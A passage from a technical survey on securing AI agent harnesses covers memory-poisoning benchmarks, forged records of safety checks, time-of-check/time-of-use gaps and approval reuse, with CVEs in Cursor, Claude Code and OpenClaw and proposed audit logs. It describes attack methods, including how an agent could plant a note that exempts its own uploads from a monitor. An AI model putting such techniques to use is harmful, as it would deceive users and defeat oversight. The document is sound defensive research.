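- nothing inspects a new procedure
- an agent that refines its procedures can entrench a harmful step, because it treats each run without an error as confirmation

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases in six attack classes. In the first session an agent reads planted text during an ordinary task, and a judge checks whether the instruction reached its memory. In the second session a user asks something related, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the planted instruction. Dash and colleagues tested the agent programs OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. The "acted on" columns count only the cases in which the agent had saved the instruction.

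| Planted text | OpenClaw saved | OpenClaw acted on | Hermes saved | Hermes acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that depends on a later user reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that seems worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
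| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The saving rate alone can be misleading. OpenClaw saved commands that depended on a later reply almost four times as often as direct ones, but multiplying the rates for the two steps gives nearly the same overall success rate, about 9% and 8%. Averaged over the attack classes, planted text changed a later session in about 5% of cases with OpenClaw and 43% with Hermes.

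Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. Hermes has a looser rule than OpenClaw about what to save, and it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Both choices help an agent with long tasks, so usefulness conflicts with safety. The comparison does not show how much each choice contributes, because the agents differ in both.

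The study's main limitation is that it tested only one model. For email, chat and web tasks, the researchers also put the planted text directly in the prompt, labeled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool as it would in normal use.

### Effects that appear sessions later

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models and measured each step of the cycle separately. Some false memories concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and others were meant to change how the agent used its tools. The table gives the range across the models. The rates for acting on a false memory cover only sessions in which the harness had recalled it.

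| Step | Preferences and beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the agent itself | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Saved by a separate memory manager | 13.6–86.4% | 5.5–82.5% |
| Recalled for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Recalled for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Acted on, related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Acted on, unrelated request | 0–6% | 6–17% |
| All steps together, related request | 41.0–73.9% | 3.0–66.0% |
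| All steps together, unrelated request | 0–1% | 0–5% |

A false memory may have no visible effect for weeks, until the user raises its subject. A safety test that exposed an agent to a bad document and then gave it unrelated work would therefore show almost no effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show why the steps need separate measurements. It saved only 6.5% of the action memories, the fewest of the six models. But when the researchers put such memories into its store, it acted on 60% of those recalled for related requests. Most of its protection came from refusing to save the memory, which would not help if another program wrote to the same store. Saving also depended on the harness. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a harness modeled on OpenAI's, but less in those modeled on Claude's and Gemini's.

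These rates come from an attack the researchers had optimized. With a cruder attack from earlier work, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 saved less than 5% of the false memories. The table therefore estimates what a skilled attacker could do, not how often such attacks happen. In hand-run tests on the public websites, ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, but the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked.

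### False records of the agent's own checks

Karamchandani and colleagues studied memories that falsely record a safety check as already done. One of their agents imported medical records and was supposed to validate them first. With forged entries in its memory, the agent skipped validation in all 50 trials with each of three models. Agents that answered questions or shopped online were misled about half the time, probably because the search results or product listings gave them competing evidence.

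This attacker could write directly to the memory store, a stronger assumption than in the studies above. A defense that flags entries that differ from the majority gave no protection in the medical task, because the forged entries were the majority. Defenses for document stores have the same weakness when they rely on majority votes among passages.

The researchers' own filter checks an entry's wording and structure for signs of forgery. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0% in the medical task and 6% in question answering, and it rejected none of 326 genuine records. However, it gave little protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the entries.

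Signing memory entries does not keep out false ones either, because a signature shows who wrote an entry but not whether it is true. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), attacks on signed memories still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. Repeating every check stopped all the attacks but eliminated the time savings from reusing genuine records. The paper's own method, which verifies that the recorded work took place, was the only defense tested that stopped the attacks and kept the savings.

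### Entries that look harmless when saved

In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied why checks fail when an agent writes an entry to memory. They tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three kinds: single entries that are harmful on their own, sets of entries that mislead only in combination, and entries that take effect only during a particular later task.

| Defense | Single entry | Combined entries | Dormant entry |
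|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |

The percentages show how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response. A check before writing to memory examines one entry at a time, so it can't account for the others the harness will retrieve with it. Ranking by source worked best against combined entries, presumably because the attack fails if any necessary piece is missing from the retrieved set.

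When the researchers removed the planted entries from what the harness retrieved, 89% to 96% of the bad responses became correct. Cleaning a poisoned memory therefore works well if the operator can find the planted entries. Entries that work in combination are the hardest to find, because each may look like an ordinary note.

### Merging that drops the limits on a claim

An agent can come to trust a memory too much even without an attacker. Suppose a tool's output lists a user's home city as Seattle, but the user has never confirmed it. If the merged memory says "The user lives in Seattle," the agent may later change the user's profile without asking. The claim may well be true, but the memory no longer shows that the user never authorized the agent to act on it.

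Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this *authority collapse*. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. The user stated the claim directly in one history, while in the other it came from a source that did not permit the later action, such as a tool's output or the assistant's own suggestion. They then tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing memory systems, with seven models.

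Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination saved none of the claims from the unauthorized histories, so no claims could lose their limits. The average rate was 17.8% of cases, but this understates the problem because the models left 74.0% of these claims out of memory. Of the 26.0% they saved, about two thirds (17.8/26.0) lost their limits.

An operator who improves an agent's recall can make authority collapse more common. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, the rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they told the models to keep the source and any endorsement as well, it fell to 9.9%.

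In another test, seven models received a ready-made memory and a task that depended on it. When the memory did not indicate its source, the models took the action in 50.3% of the cases where it was unauthorized and 49.4% of the cases where the user had authorized it. They could not distinguish the two cases because the memory was the same in both. Naming the source in the memory's text changed these rates only to 40.5% and 53.6%, while a separate label stating what the memory could be used for changed them to 5.8% and 53.9%. For most of the models, the label was far more effective at preventing unauthorized actions than text they had to interpret.

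### Memories that were once correct

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents with different kinds of memory perform when a fact reverses. A simulated agent had to choose a tool for each task, and partway through the series a different tool became the right one. With an *append-only* memory, which adds new entries without removing old ones, the agent did well until the reversal. Afterward it succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory and 95.0% for one whose memory revoked contradicted entries. A version of the test that ran real programs on real files gave almost the same results.

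A simple condition explains how a memory can be worse than none. Let *ξ* be the chance that a stale entry reaches the agent, *η* the chance that the agent then follows it, and *b* the improvement in the success rate from entries that are still correct. The memory does more harm than good if

*ξη* > *b*

If a stale entry appears in 60% of tasks, the agent follows it 70% of the time, and following it turns a success into a failure, the entry lowers the agent's success rate by 42 percentage points. The agent would do better without memory unless the other entries raised its success rate by at least that much.

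TEPA stores each memory under a key, such as "tool for reading this kind of file", and counts how often later evidence supports it (*s*) or contradicts it (*f*). It estimates the chance that the memory is still valid as

*q* = (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2)

and revokes the memory if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own, this rule would react slowly to a memory with a long record of success. After ten successes it would take 25 failures to bring *q* below 0.3. A second rule therefore looks only at recent results and revokes the memory if about a third or fewer of them were successes. Revoked entries stay in an archive, so people can still see what the agent believed earlier.

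Replacing the old entry with the newest one did not help in this test because the agent saved only successful experiences. The stale entry stayed until the agent happened to succeed with another tool. But replacement is enough when the system receives updates directly. On a separate benchmark that gave the new facts as plain statements, replacement and revocation both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory.

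The evidence for revocation is weaker than it looks from the 95% figure. Fixed programs made the decisions in the tool tests, so those tests measured how the memory rules behave, not how a language model handles conflicting notes. In a test where user preferences changed, revocation with an extra validation step did no better overall than having no memory. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 4%.

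Revoking an outdated entry also depends on recognizing the conflict. "Lives in Boston" directly contradicts "lives in Seattle," but the move also makes saved restaurant tips and commuting plans useless without contradicting them. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording dependencies between memories, so that a change to one triggers a check of those that depend on it. It also keeps outdated entries as history, because they still correctly answer questions about the past.

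*STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 conflicts between old and new information, found that a model may recognize a memory as outdated and still not use the new information. Models were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true.

### What the defenses gain and cost

The table compares several defenses by the failures they prevent and the useful work they preserve. The studies used different measures of both, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

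| Defense | Failures | Useful work | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check before writing | 62.6% → 20.1% | 94.4% → 93.7% | Gao and colleagues |
| Several defenses combined | 62.6% → 10.7% | 94.4% → 93.8% | Gao and colleagues |
| Labels for permitted use | 16.9% → 0% | 39.7% → 40.0% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Strictest label for every memory | 50.3% → 5.1% | 49.4% → 5.1% | Zhan and colleagues |
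| Revoking contradicted entries | 79.0% → 5.0% | 21.0% → 95.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| No memory at all | 50.3% → 0% | 49.4% → 0% | Zhan and colleagues |

Labels for permitted use best balanced preventing unauthorized actions with allowing useful work. In that test, a model assigned the labels automatically, and the agent took none of the 350 unauthorized actions, so the true rate is probably below about 1%. Useful work stayed near 40%, partly because the merging step had already dropped many of the claims the agent needed, which labels cannot restore.

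The labels also have to survive every later rewrite. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of its contents, a single untrusted message makes the whole summary untrusted. This resembles the strictest-label row, where the agent lost almost all its useful work. They suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, and warn that an attacker can target the model that assigns the labels.

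Instructions not to save memories from outside documents are easy to add but unreliable. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, a plain warning reduced the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved such memories only from 99.8% to 94.6%. An automatically optimized warning cut it to 1.2%, and ordinary requests to save something still worked. But when the attack was adapted to the optimized warning, the rate rose from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6.

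Existing prompt injection filters also miss many attacks. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 67.7% of the planted text and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. It caught 84.4% of attacks with recognizable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experience. Retraining or adapting the filters helped little.

None of these studies measured the benefit of isolation, such as keeping a separate memory for each source or user, though Dash and colleagues recommend isolating sources. The last row of the table shows only the extreme case, in which the agent has no memory and cannot do the tasks that need it. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) advises operators to enforce isolation outside the model and to recheck entries for age and tampering when the harness retrieves them. It also describes checks that Microsoft 365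 Copilot runs before saving a memory, but gives no figures for how well they work.

### A monitor with a memory of its own

None of these studies tested a monitor's own memory, so the risks described here are inferred. A monitor with memory could stop repeating alarms that reviewers have already dismissed. But much of what it reads comes from the agent it is checking. For example, an agent might claim in a transcript that the security team has approved a nightly upload. If the monitor's note says only "Nightly uploads are approved," without recording that the claim came from the agent, the agent has in effect exempted its own uploads from monitoring.

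Labels for permitted use could allow a note based on a transcript to make the monitor more suspicious, but allow only a reviewer's decision, recorded by the harness, to make it less so. A false note could then only make the monitor too suspicious, which is the safer error, as it is when a monitor reuses only cached alarms. The reviewer's decision would also need an end date or a way to revoke it.

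A test could run the same series of transcripts through a monitor with an empty memory, then an accurate one, then one with planted or outdated entries. Some of the later transcripts would have to cover the same subjects as those entries, because Pulipaka and colleagues found almost no effect on unrelated requests. The test needs the empty memory because Zhou and colleagues' results show that an agent can do worse with a stale memory than with none.

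## Approvals and checks that no longer match what is executed

Saved approvals and checks can have the same TOCTOU flaw as the Unix programs that Bishop and Dilger analyzed, but agents leave far more time between the check and the action. A Unix program can check a file and open it within microseconds, while an agent checks with one tool call, reasons about the result, and acts with another call. Usually nothing locks the file, page or account in the meantime. If a person has to approve the action, the gap may last for hours.

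Even without an attacker, a longer wait makes a change more likely. If something changes at random at an average rate *r*, the chance of at least one change during a delay *t* is

1 − e^(−*rt*)

The table applies this to a file that changes once an hour on average and a web page that changes every ten seconds on average.

| Delay | File | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (one tool checks and acts) | 0.003% | 1% |
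| 2 seconds (two tool calls) | 0.06% | 18% |
| 10 seconds (a browser agent plans a click) | 0.3% | 63% |
| 30 minutes (a person approves) | 39% | almost 100% |

The formula assumes that changes happen independently of the check. An adversary who can see the check, or guess how long the agent will take, can make a change after the check and before the agent acts. A file that normally changes once a year is then no safer than one that changes every hour.

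### The 66 tasks of TOCTOU-Bench

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents that handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those that need only one tool call from its 97 tasks, and called the remaining 66 TOCTOU-Bench. They marked a task as vulnerable if its reference solution reads something, such as a calendar, and a later step relies on it not having changed. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. Nobody attacked the agents, so the label means only that a change could matter.

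They tested three countermeasures, mainly with the model GPT-4o:

- **Prompt rewriting:** A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of tasks with vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring:** GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and lists pairs of tools that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then stops the agent when its calls match one of these pairs. It caught 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions but only 14% of the vulnerable plans that the agent itself wrote.
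- **Tool fusing:** The harness combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model no longer reasons between the two steps. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

The monitor did poorly because it had access only to the tools, not the user's request. Reading a calendar and then creating an event is risky if the event needs a free slot, but harmless if the agent read the calendar for another reason.

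With all three countermeasures, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five in a set of 66 tasks. The average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since a monitor that catches 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight. If so, both percentages would leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

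Tool fusing had the clearest effect, but it only shortens the gap between the check and the action. Another program can still change the calendar during the remaining 0.08 seconds unless the calendar service locks it. Fusing also works only when the model has nothing to decide between the two steps. For example, it can't combine reading an email with sending money if the model must read the email to decide whether to pay.

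### Ten browser agents on changing pages

A browser agent can act on outdated information within a single step, because the page may change while the model decides where to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten popular open-source agents on nine pages built for the study and five tasks on real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance.

| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
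|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up appears where the button was | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that handled layout changes select a page element by its identity, while the other seven click at screen coordinates. Selecting by identity works like the file descriptor that fixed sendmail. If the button moves, the click follows it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. But this does not help when the price beside the button changes.

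Buying a ticket above the user's limit is a more serious failure than reporting a price that has just changed. In two of the real-website cases, the agent had to report a price that updates every few seconds, and it failed if the price changed before it answered. A person reading the price aloud could fail in the same way.

An agent can respond on time and still act on an outdated observation. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) compared agents on a live interface with the same agents on a paused one. On two tasks, success fell from 100% on the paused interface to 0% on the live one, even though the agent met the response deadline. In one of these tasks, the agent clicked where it had last seen a slowly moving balloon.

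Jiang and colleagues' defense, pre-execution validation, records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model plans. Just before the action, it checks the record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. They added it to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed in every case without the defense and in none with it. A warning in the prompt about page updates made no measurable difference.

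The check took less than 0.05 seconds per step, but it left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked how often an attacker could hit that gap. If planning takes a random time between *a* and *b* seconds and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, the best chance of hitting it with one change is

*w*/(*b* − *a*)

For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this gives 0.13/5, or 2.6%. Two attack strategies, each run in 1,000 real trials, succeeded 2 and 3 times, about a tenth as often as the formula allows. Real planning times do not follow the model exactly, which may explain part of the difference. An attacker who can retry many times would still eventually succeed.

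The defense could make the agent almost useless on pages that change often. If a price changes every three seconds on average and the model plans for ten seconds, the chance of no change is e^(−10/3), or about 4%, so the defense would cancel about 96% of actions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses, but they did not measure how often this happens. The defense also cannot detect a change on the website's server that the page does not yet show.

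### When a guardrail's verdict expires

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) provides some direct evidence about monitors. It studied language models used as guardrails for automatic control systems. The guardrail approves or rejects each action before it takes effect, but the system keeps changing while the guardrail decides. The five simulated systems included a sensor network, a self-repairing online marketplace and a job scheduler.

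A fixed program evaluated whether each proposed action was acceptable at the time of the check, and again eight simulation steps later. The result changed for 5.3% of actions in the most stable system and 48.4% in the least stable. These figures include both actions that became acceptable and actions that stopped being acceptable.

A faster guardrail would help in only some of these systems. In the marketplace, 16.5% of verdicts changed after one step and 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, about 48% had already changed after one step, so reducing the delay from eight steps to one would make almost no difference.

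Shraga and colleagues' remedy gives each approval its own expiry time instead of a fixed one:

steps until expiry = distance from the limit / recent change per step

Suppose a network loses 6% of its data packets, the limit is 10%, and the loss rate has recently changed by about 1 percentage point per step. An approval then lasts four steps, because the loss rate could reach the limit in that time. If the guardrail takes two seconds and the system acts every quarter of a second, the approval arrives eight steps late, so the system uses a safe fallback action instead. At a delay of eight steps, this method reduced the share of approvals that had expired before use from 3.4–24.7%, depending on the system, to 0–1.8%.

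The formula assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, so a sudden jump can make it fail. In the main test, the fixed program, not a language model, gave the approvals, which kept ordinary misjudgments out of the results. In a separate check, each of four language model judges approved some actions that were unacceptable by the time of use, but those errors include both approvals that had expired and approvals that were wrong when given. A monitor of coding agents could not easily use the formula, because a command to delete a file has no measured distance from a limit.

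### Vulnerabilities in Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw

These checks went out of date within seconds, but a saved approval can remain in force for months. Cursor, an AI code editor, can run outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI programs to tools. Cursor asked the user once whether to trust a project's MCP configuration file. According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-54136, an attacker could later replace the approved command with a malicious one, and Cursor would run it without asking again. The attacker needed permission to edit the shared project or files on the user's machine. The record lists the flaw's severity as 7.2 out of 10.

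In effect, the approval had an incomplete key, which identified the configuration but not its contents. Check Point, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *CVE-2025-54136* that it told Cursor on July 16, 2025, and that Cursor released the fixed version 1.3 on July 29. Any change to the file, even an added space, now triggers a new request for approval. This strict rule produces extra prompts, and people who see too many may stop reading them. A looser rule would require deciding which edits are harmless, and a wrong decision could reopen the flaw.

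Two flaws in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let actions run before the user had decided whether to trust a project. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed both in the US National Vulnerability Database. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user accepted the trust dialog (CVE-2025-59536). The other flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, could leak data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user confirmed trust (CVE-2026-21852). The program has to block such actions until the user answers. Checking the approval again would not have helped, because the user had not yet given one.

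OpenClaw, which confines the agent's file writes to a restricted folder called a sandbox, had a classic Unix TOCTOU flaw. MITRE's *Symlink Swap Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge Writes* (2026), the record of CVE-2026-44112, explains that someone could redirect a write outside the sandbox by changing a file link during the operation. Version 2026.4.22 fixed this. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenShell FS bridge writes stay pinned to the sandbox mount root* (2026), OpenClaw now checks the file's real location, rejects unsafe links and writes through functions that cannot leave the sandbox.

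Severity ratings for this flaw differ widely. The official record rates it 9.6 out of 10 under one version of the standard scoring system and 8.4 under a newer version, while GitHub rates it 5.3 and 6.0, respectively. GitHub rates the attack as difficult, with effects limited to the vulnerable program, whereas the official record rates it as easy and able to affect other systems. At publication, the official records for the Cursor and OpenClaw flaws listed no known exploitation.

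### One approval, several executions

An approval can match the action exactly and still permit too much if the agent uses it twice. Suppose a user approves a transfer of $500. The bank makes the transfer, but its confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent concludes that the transfer may have failed and asks to make it again.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents do this. They gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and password changes, and made the outcome uncertain in four ways. With three runs of each combination, this produced 10,152 runs. The agent requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them:

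| Cause of the uncertainty | Runs with a repeated request |
|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

These rates apply only when something has gone wrong, so they do not measure how often agents repeat actions in normal use. A repeated request causes a second payment only if the surrounding system allows it.

A common safeguard is a single-use token, a digital permit that the system rejects after its first use. It did not prevent repeated actions in these tests. The system rejected the old token but issued a new one for every repeated request, because it did not record that the tokens came from the same approval. Three other published defenses, which check whether an action is authorized, also allowed all the repeats that Xu and colleagues tested.

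Their own method, CapLease, counts executions per approval:

1. It saves one record for each confirmation by the user, with the exact action and the number of times it may run. A repeated request returns the same record.
2. Before the action runs, it claims one of the permitted executions in a single database operation, so two workers cannot both claim it.
3. It sends the action with a fixed identifier. If the reply gets lost, it tries again with the same identifier, and the receiver returns the earlier result instead of repeating the payment.
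4. When it receives proof of completion, it marks the execution as finished.

If the user wants to send another $500, a new confirmation creates a new record. Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted the program at different points in 12,000 tests, and CapLease produced no duplicate payments or other duplicate effects. A central server that kept the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the saved count, not the form of the permit. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping such counts outside the prompt because a rollback may remove them from the transcript.

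The guarantee has two main limits. If the receiver does not recognize the identifier, CapLease can limit how many executions it permits but cannot ensure that only one payment is made. The guarantee also depends on CapLease recognizing when two differently worded requests mean the same thing. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent requests it failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%.

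### What each remedy covers

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the approval to a hash of the content | Running a command or file that changed after approval | Changes to anything outside the hash |
| Check again just before use | Relying on a check made long before | Changes in the gap after the last check |
| Join the check and the action | Any change between them | Systems that offer no combined operation, including most live web pages |
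| Limit the number of executions | Repeated use of one approval | A first execution that was already wrong |

*Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a data pipeline in which the check records a hash of every file it examines. The publishing step computes the hashes again and stops if any differ, so nobody can swap in a different file under the same name. The same mechanism would apply to a monitor, though this is an inference. If a monitor approves a command that runs a script, the hash has to cover both the command and the script, because the agent may be able to edit the script after the approval.

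A hash of a whole live web page would change with every new advertisement, but a narrower check can cover only the details that matter. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees et al., 2026) describes a method in which the browser reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form it is about to submit. The browser shows these details outside the web page, where the page cannot alter them, and checks them again before sending the form. In a test with 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this method, depending on the model, and never with it. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the method wrongly blocked none. However, a program played the part of the user, so the test did not measure how carefully real people would read the details.

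An unchanged action can also become wrong when its circumstances change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice that is approved before the company blocks its vendor. A hash of the invoice would still match, so the proposed system also ties the approval to the relevant business data. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a support ticket passes its check although a newer approval has replaced the one the agent holds. A check just before use therefore has to examine the current data and confirm that the approval is still in force.

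The check also has to cover every route to the action. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which rechecks permissions at the point where an action takes effect, warns that direct calls, shell commands and recovery procedures can bypass the check. In one of its tests, an action sent by an unprotected route took effect immediately, even though all the checks on the normal route still worked.

Combining the check and the action into one step removes the gap entirely, but whoever controls the resource has to support it. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenShell FS bridge reads pin and verify the opened file* (2026), OpenClaw now does something close to this when reading files. It opens the file first, then verifies that opened file before returning its contents. Browsers offer no general equivalent for actions on a page. Jiang and colleagues suggest a feature that would let an agent submit a click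 with a condition, so that the browser would click only if the condition still held. Until such a feature exists, the website's server can sometimes enforce the condition, for example by accepting an order with a maximum price.

All four remedies check one action at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that actions a user would allow separately can add up to something the user has forbidden. An agent might copy customer records into a spreadsheet, put the spreadsheet in a shared folder, and invite an outside contractor to the folder. Each approval could match its action exactly, even though the user had said not to share customer data. The paper proposes that the approval request quote the user's original restriction and describe the combined effect of the new action and the relevant earlier ones, with links to the evidence.

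## Audit records for saved and transferred state

An agent harness constantly moves information between the prompt, the transcript, the memory and the outside world. Ordinary agent logs record model calls and tool calls but little about these moves, so an investigator may see that an agent did something wrong but be unable to find where the error entered. In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia of Google proposed that the harness write a record whenever it moves state. Nobody has tested such records in a deployed monitor, so what follows about monitoring is an inference.

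### Four stores and eight transfers

The proposal divides an agent's state into four stores:

- the working context, meaning the prompt and the KV cache computed from it
- the session history, meaning the transcript, which the harness keeps outside the prompt
- the environment, such as the files, web pages and applications the agent acts on
- persistent memory

The harness keeps approvals and the audit log somewhere else, where the agent cannot change them. It moves state in eight ways:

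| Transfer | What the harness does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Brings tool output or a web page into the context | The text contains a prompt injection |
| Context assembly | Loads rule files, tool descriptions and memories | A memory conflicts with the task or does not belong in it |
| Compaction | Replaces older messages with a summary or placeholder | The summary omits a user's rule |
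| Memory write | Saves text from the session | Nobody verified the text |
| Consolidation | Merges memories | The merged entry loses its source |
| Action | Changes something in the environment | The approval does not cover the action |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state | Part of the abandoned state remains |
| Delegation | Passes a task to another agent | The other agent gets too many permissions |

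Shah and Kathrotia group these failures into three modes: the transfer admits unchecked content, loses information when rewriting content, or restores state incompletely. Staleness fits this scheme awkwardly, because they discuss outdated memories under lossy rewriting, but a memory can become outdated without being rewritten.

### What a record contains

Every transfer produces a record in the same format, with these main fields:

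- the type of transfer, the session, the step and the time
- who or what acted, under which approval, and how many times the agent has already used that approval
- an identifier, a content hash and trust labels for each piece of text that went in, and the same for each piece that came out
- the checks the harness ran, their results, and whether a fixed program or a model made each one
- for actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the saved files, transcript and memory, tied to that of the server's cache
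- the hash of the previous record

The identifiers let an investigator trace text across transfers, because the output in one record is the input in another. The last field of each record is a cryptographic hash of the previous record, which makes the log a *hash chain*. If someone changes record 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 6. An intruder could hide the change by rewriting record 6 and every record after it, so the chain helps only if some later hash is kept where the intruder can't alter it.

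Approvals and times are worth listing because existing logs often lack them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through a program that checks rules such as "a payment needs an earlier approval." None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined contained an explicit approval, so the program had to flag every action of a risky type. It flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

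An empty approval field would not have helped in AgentDojo, because the user gives one instruction and then has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose rules require agents to get confirmation before they change data, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained an approval before the change.

### A failure in five steps

Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the records with a chain of errors that crosses two sessions:

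| Step | What happens | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a web page with a planted instruction | The page's source, its hash and an "untrusted" label |
| 2 | The long page triggers compaction, and the summary omits a user's rule | The rule was on the list before compaction and is missing afterward |
| 3 | The agent saves content from the page to memory | A link from the memory to the page |
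| 4 | In a later session, the agent recalls the memory and takes a forbidden action | Links from the action to the memory, and the permission the agent used |
| 5 | The harness restores the files, but the server keeps the session's KV state | The restored files have no new cache identifier |

An investigator can start at the forbidden action and follow the links back to the web page. The later session's transcript contains the memory but not the page, so the harness has to keep the part of the earlier transcript the memory came from for as long as the memory exists.

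The last row depends on access to the server. Some commercial services hide their cache state, so the harness records that the identifier is missing and resends the prompt in a way that avoids the old cache.

### Checks by a program and checks by a model

A deterministic program makes most of the checks. It can compare the hashes of rule files, confirm that a second agent received no permissions the first one lacked, or look for names and numbers that disappeared during compaction.

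A program cannot reliably check whether a reworded rule still means the same thing. A text comparison can detect when "never spend more than $100" loses its number. But if "ask me before deleting anything" becomes "be careful when deleting," there may be no name or number to compare, so the harness needs a model to judge the meaning.

An outsider may have written some of the text the model judges, and a prompt injection there could make the model report that a missing rule survived. The log would then record a false "passed." Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the rules from the user's messages before any outside text enters the context, so that an attacker can't alter the list. A model then looks for each rule in the summary, and a fixed program blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. The model still has to read the summary, so an injection there could still affect its judgment.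 Saving the model's prompt and answer lets an auditor find a bad judgment later but does not prevent it.

Giving the model a narrower job reduces the risk. In the memory tests by Zhan and colleagues, the model only picked the message that best supported a memory, and a fixed rule assigned a label based on that message's sender. The labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories, but 27 memories (about 0.6%) received too much authority. Text written to confuse the labeler would presumably cause more errors.

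Deterministic checks can also fail if they rely on data that an outsider can write. One rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested allowed an action if its recipient appeared in earlier account or directory data. Adding one line of text made the check accept the recipient in 94% of the flagged banking runs and 99% of the flagged office runs. When they changed the rule to accept only answers to lookups the agent had made, both figures fell to zero. The two versions gave identical results on runs without this tampering, so an evaluation without an attacker would have rated them equally.

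### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built a working version and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half the runs had an injected fault, with 20 runs for each of six kinds: planted text with a false source, rules lost in compaction, memories that lost the limits on their use, approvals reused after a rollback, leftover server state, and violations by a second agent. They compared their records with a log of tool calls only and an OpenTelemetry-style log, which follows a common standard for tracing software.

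| Log | Faults detected | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |
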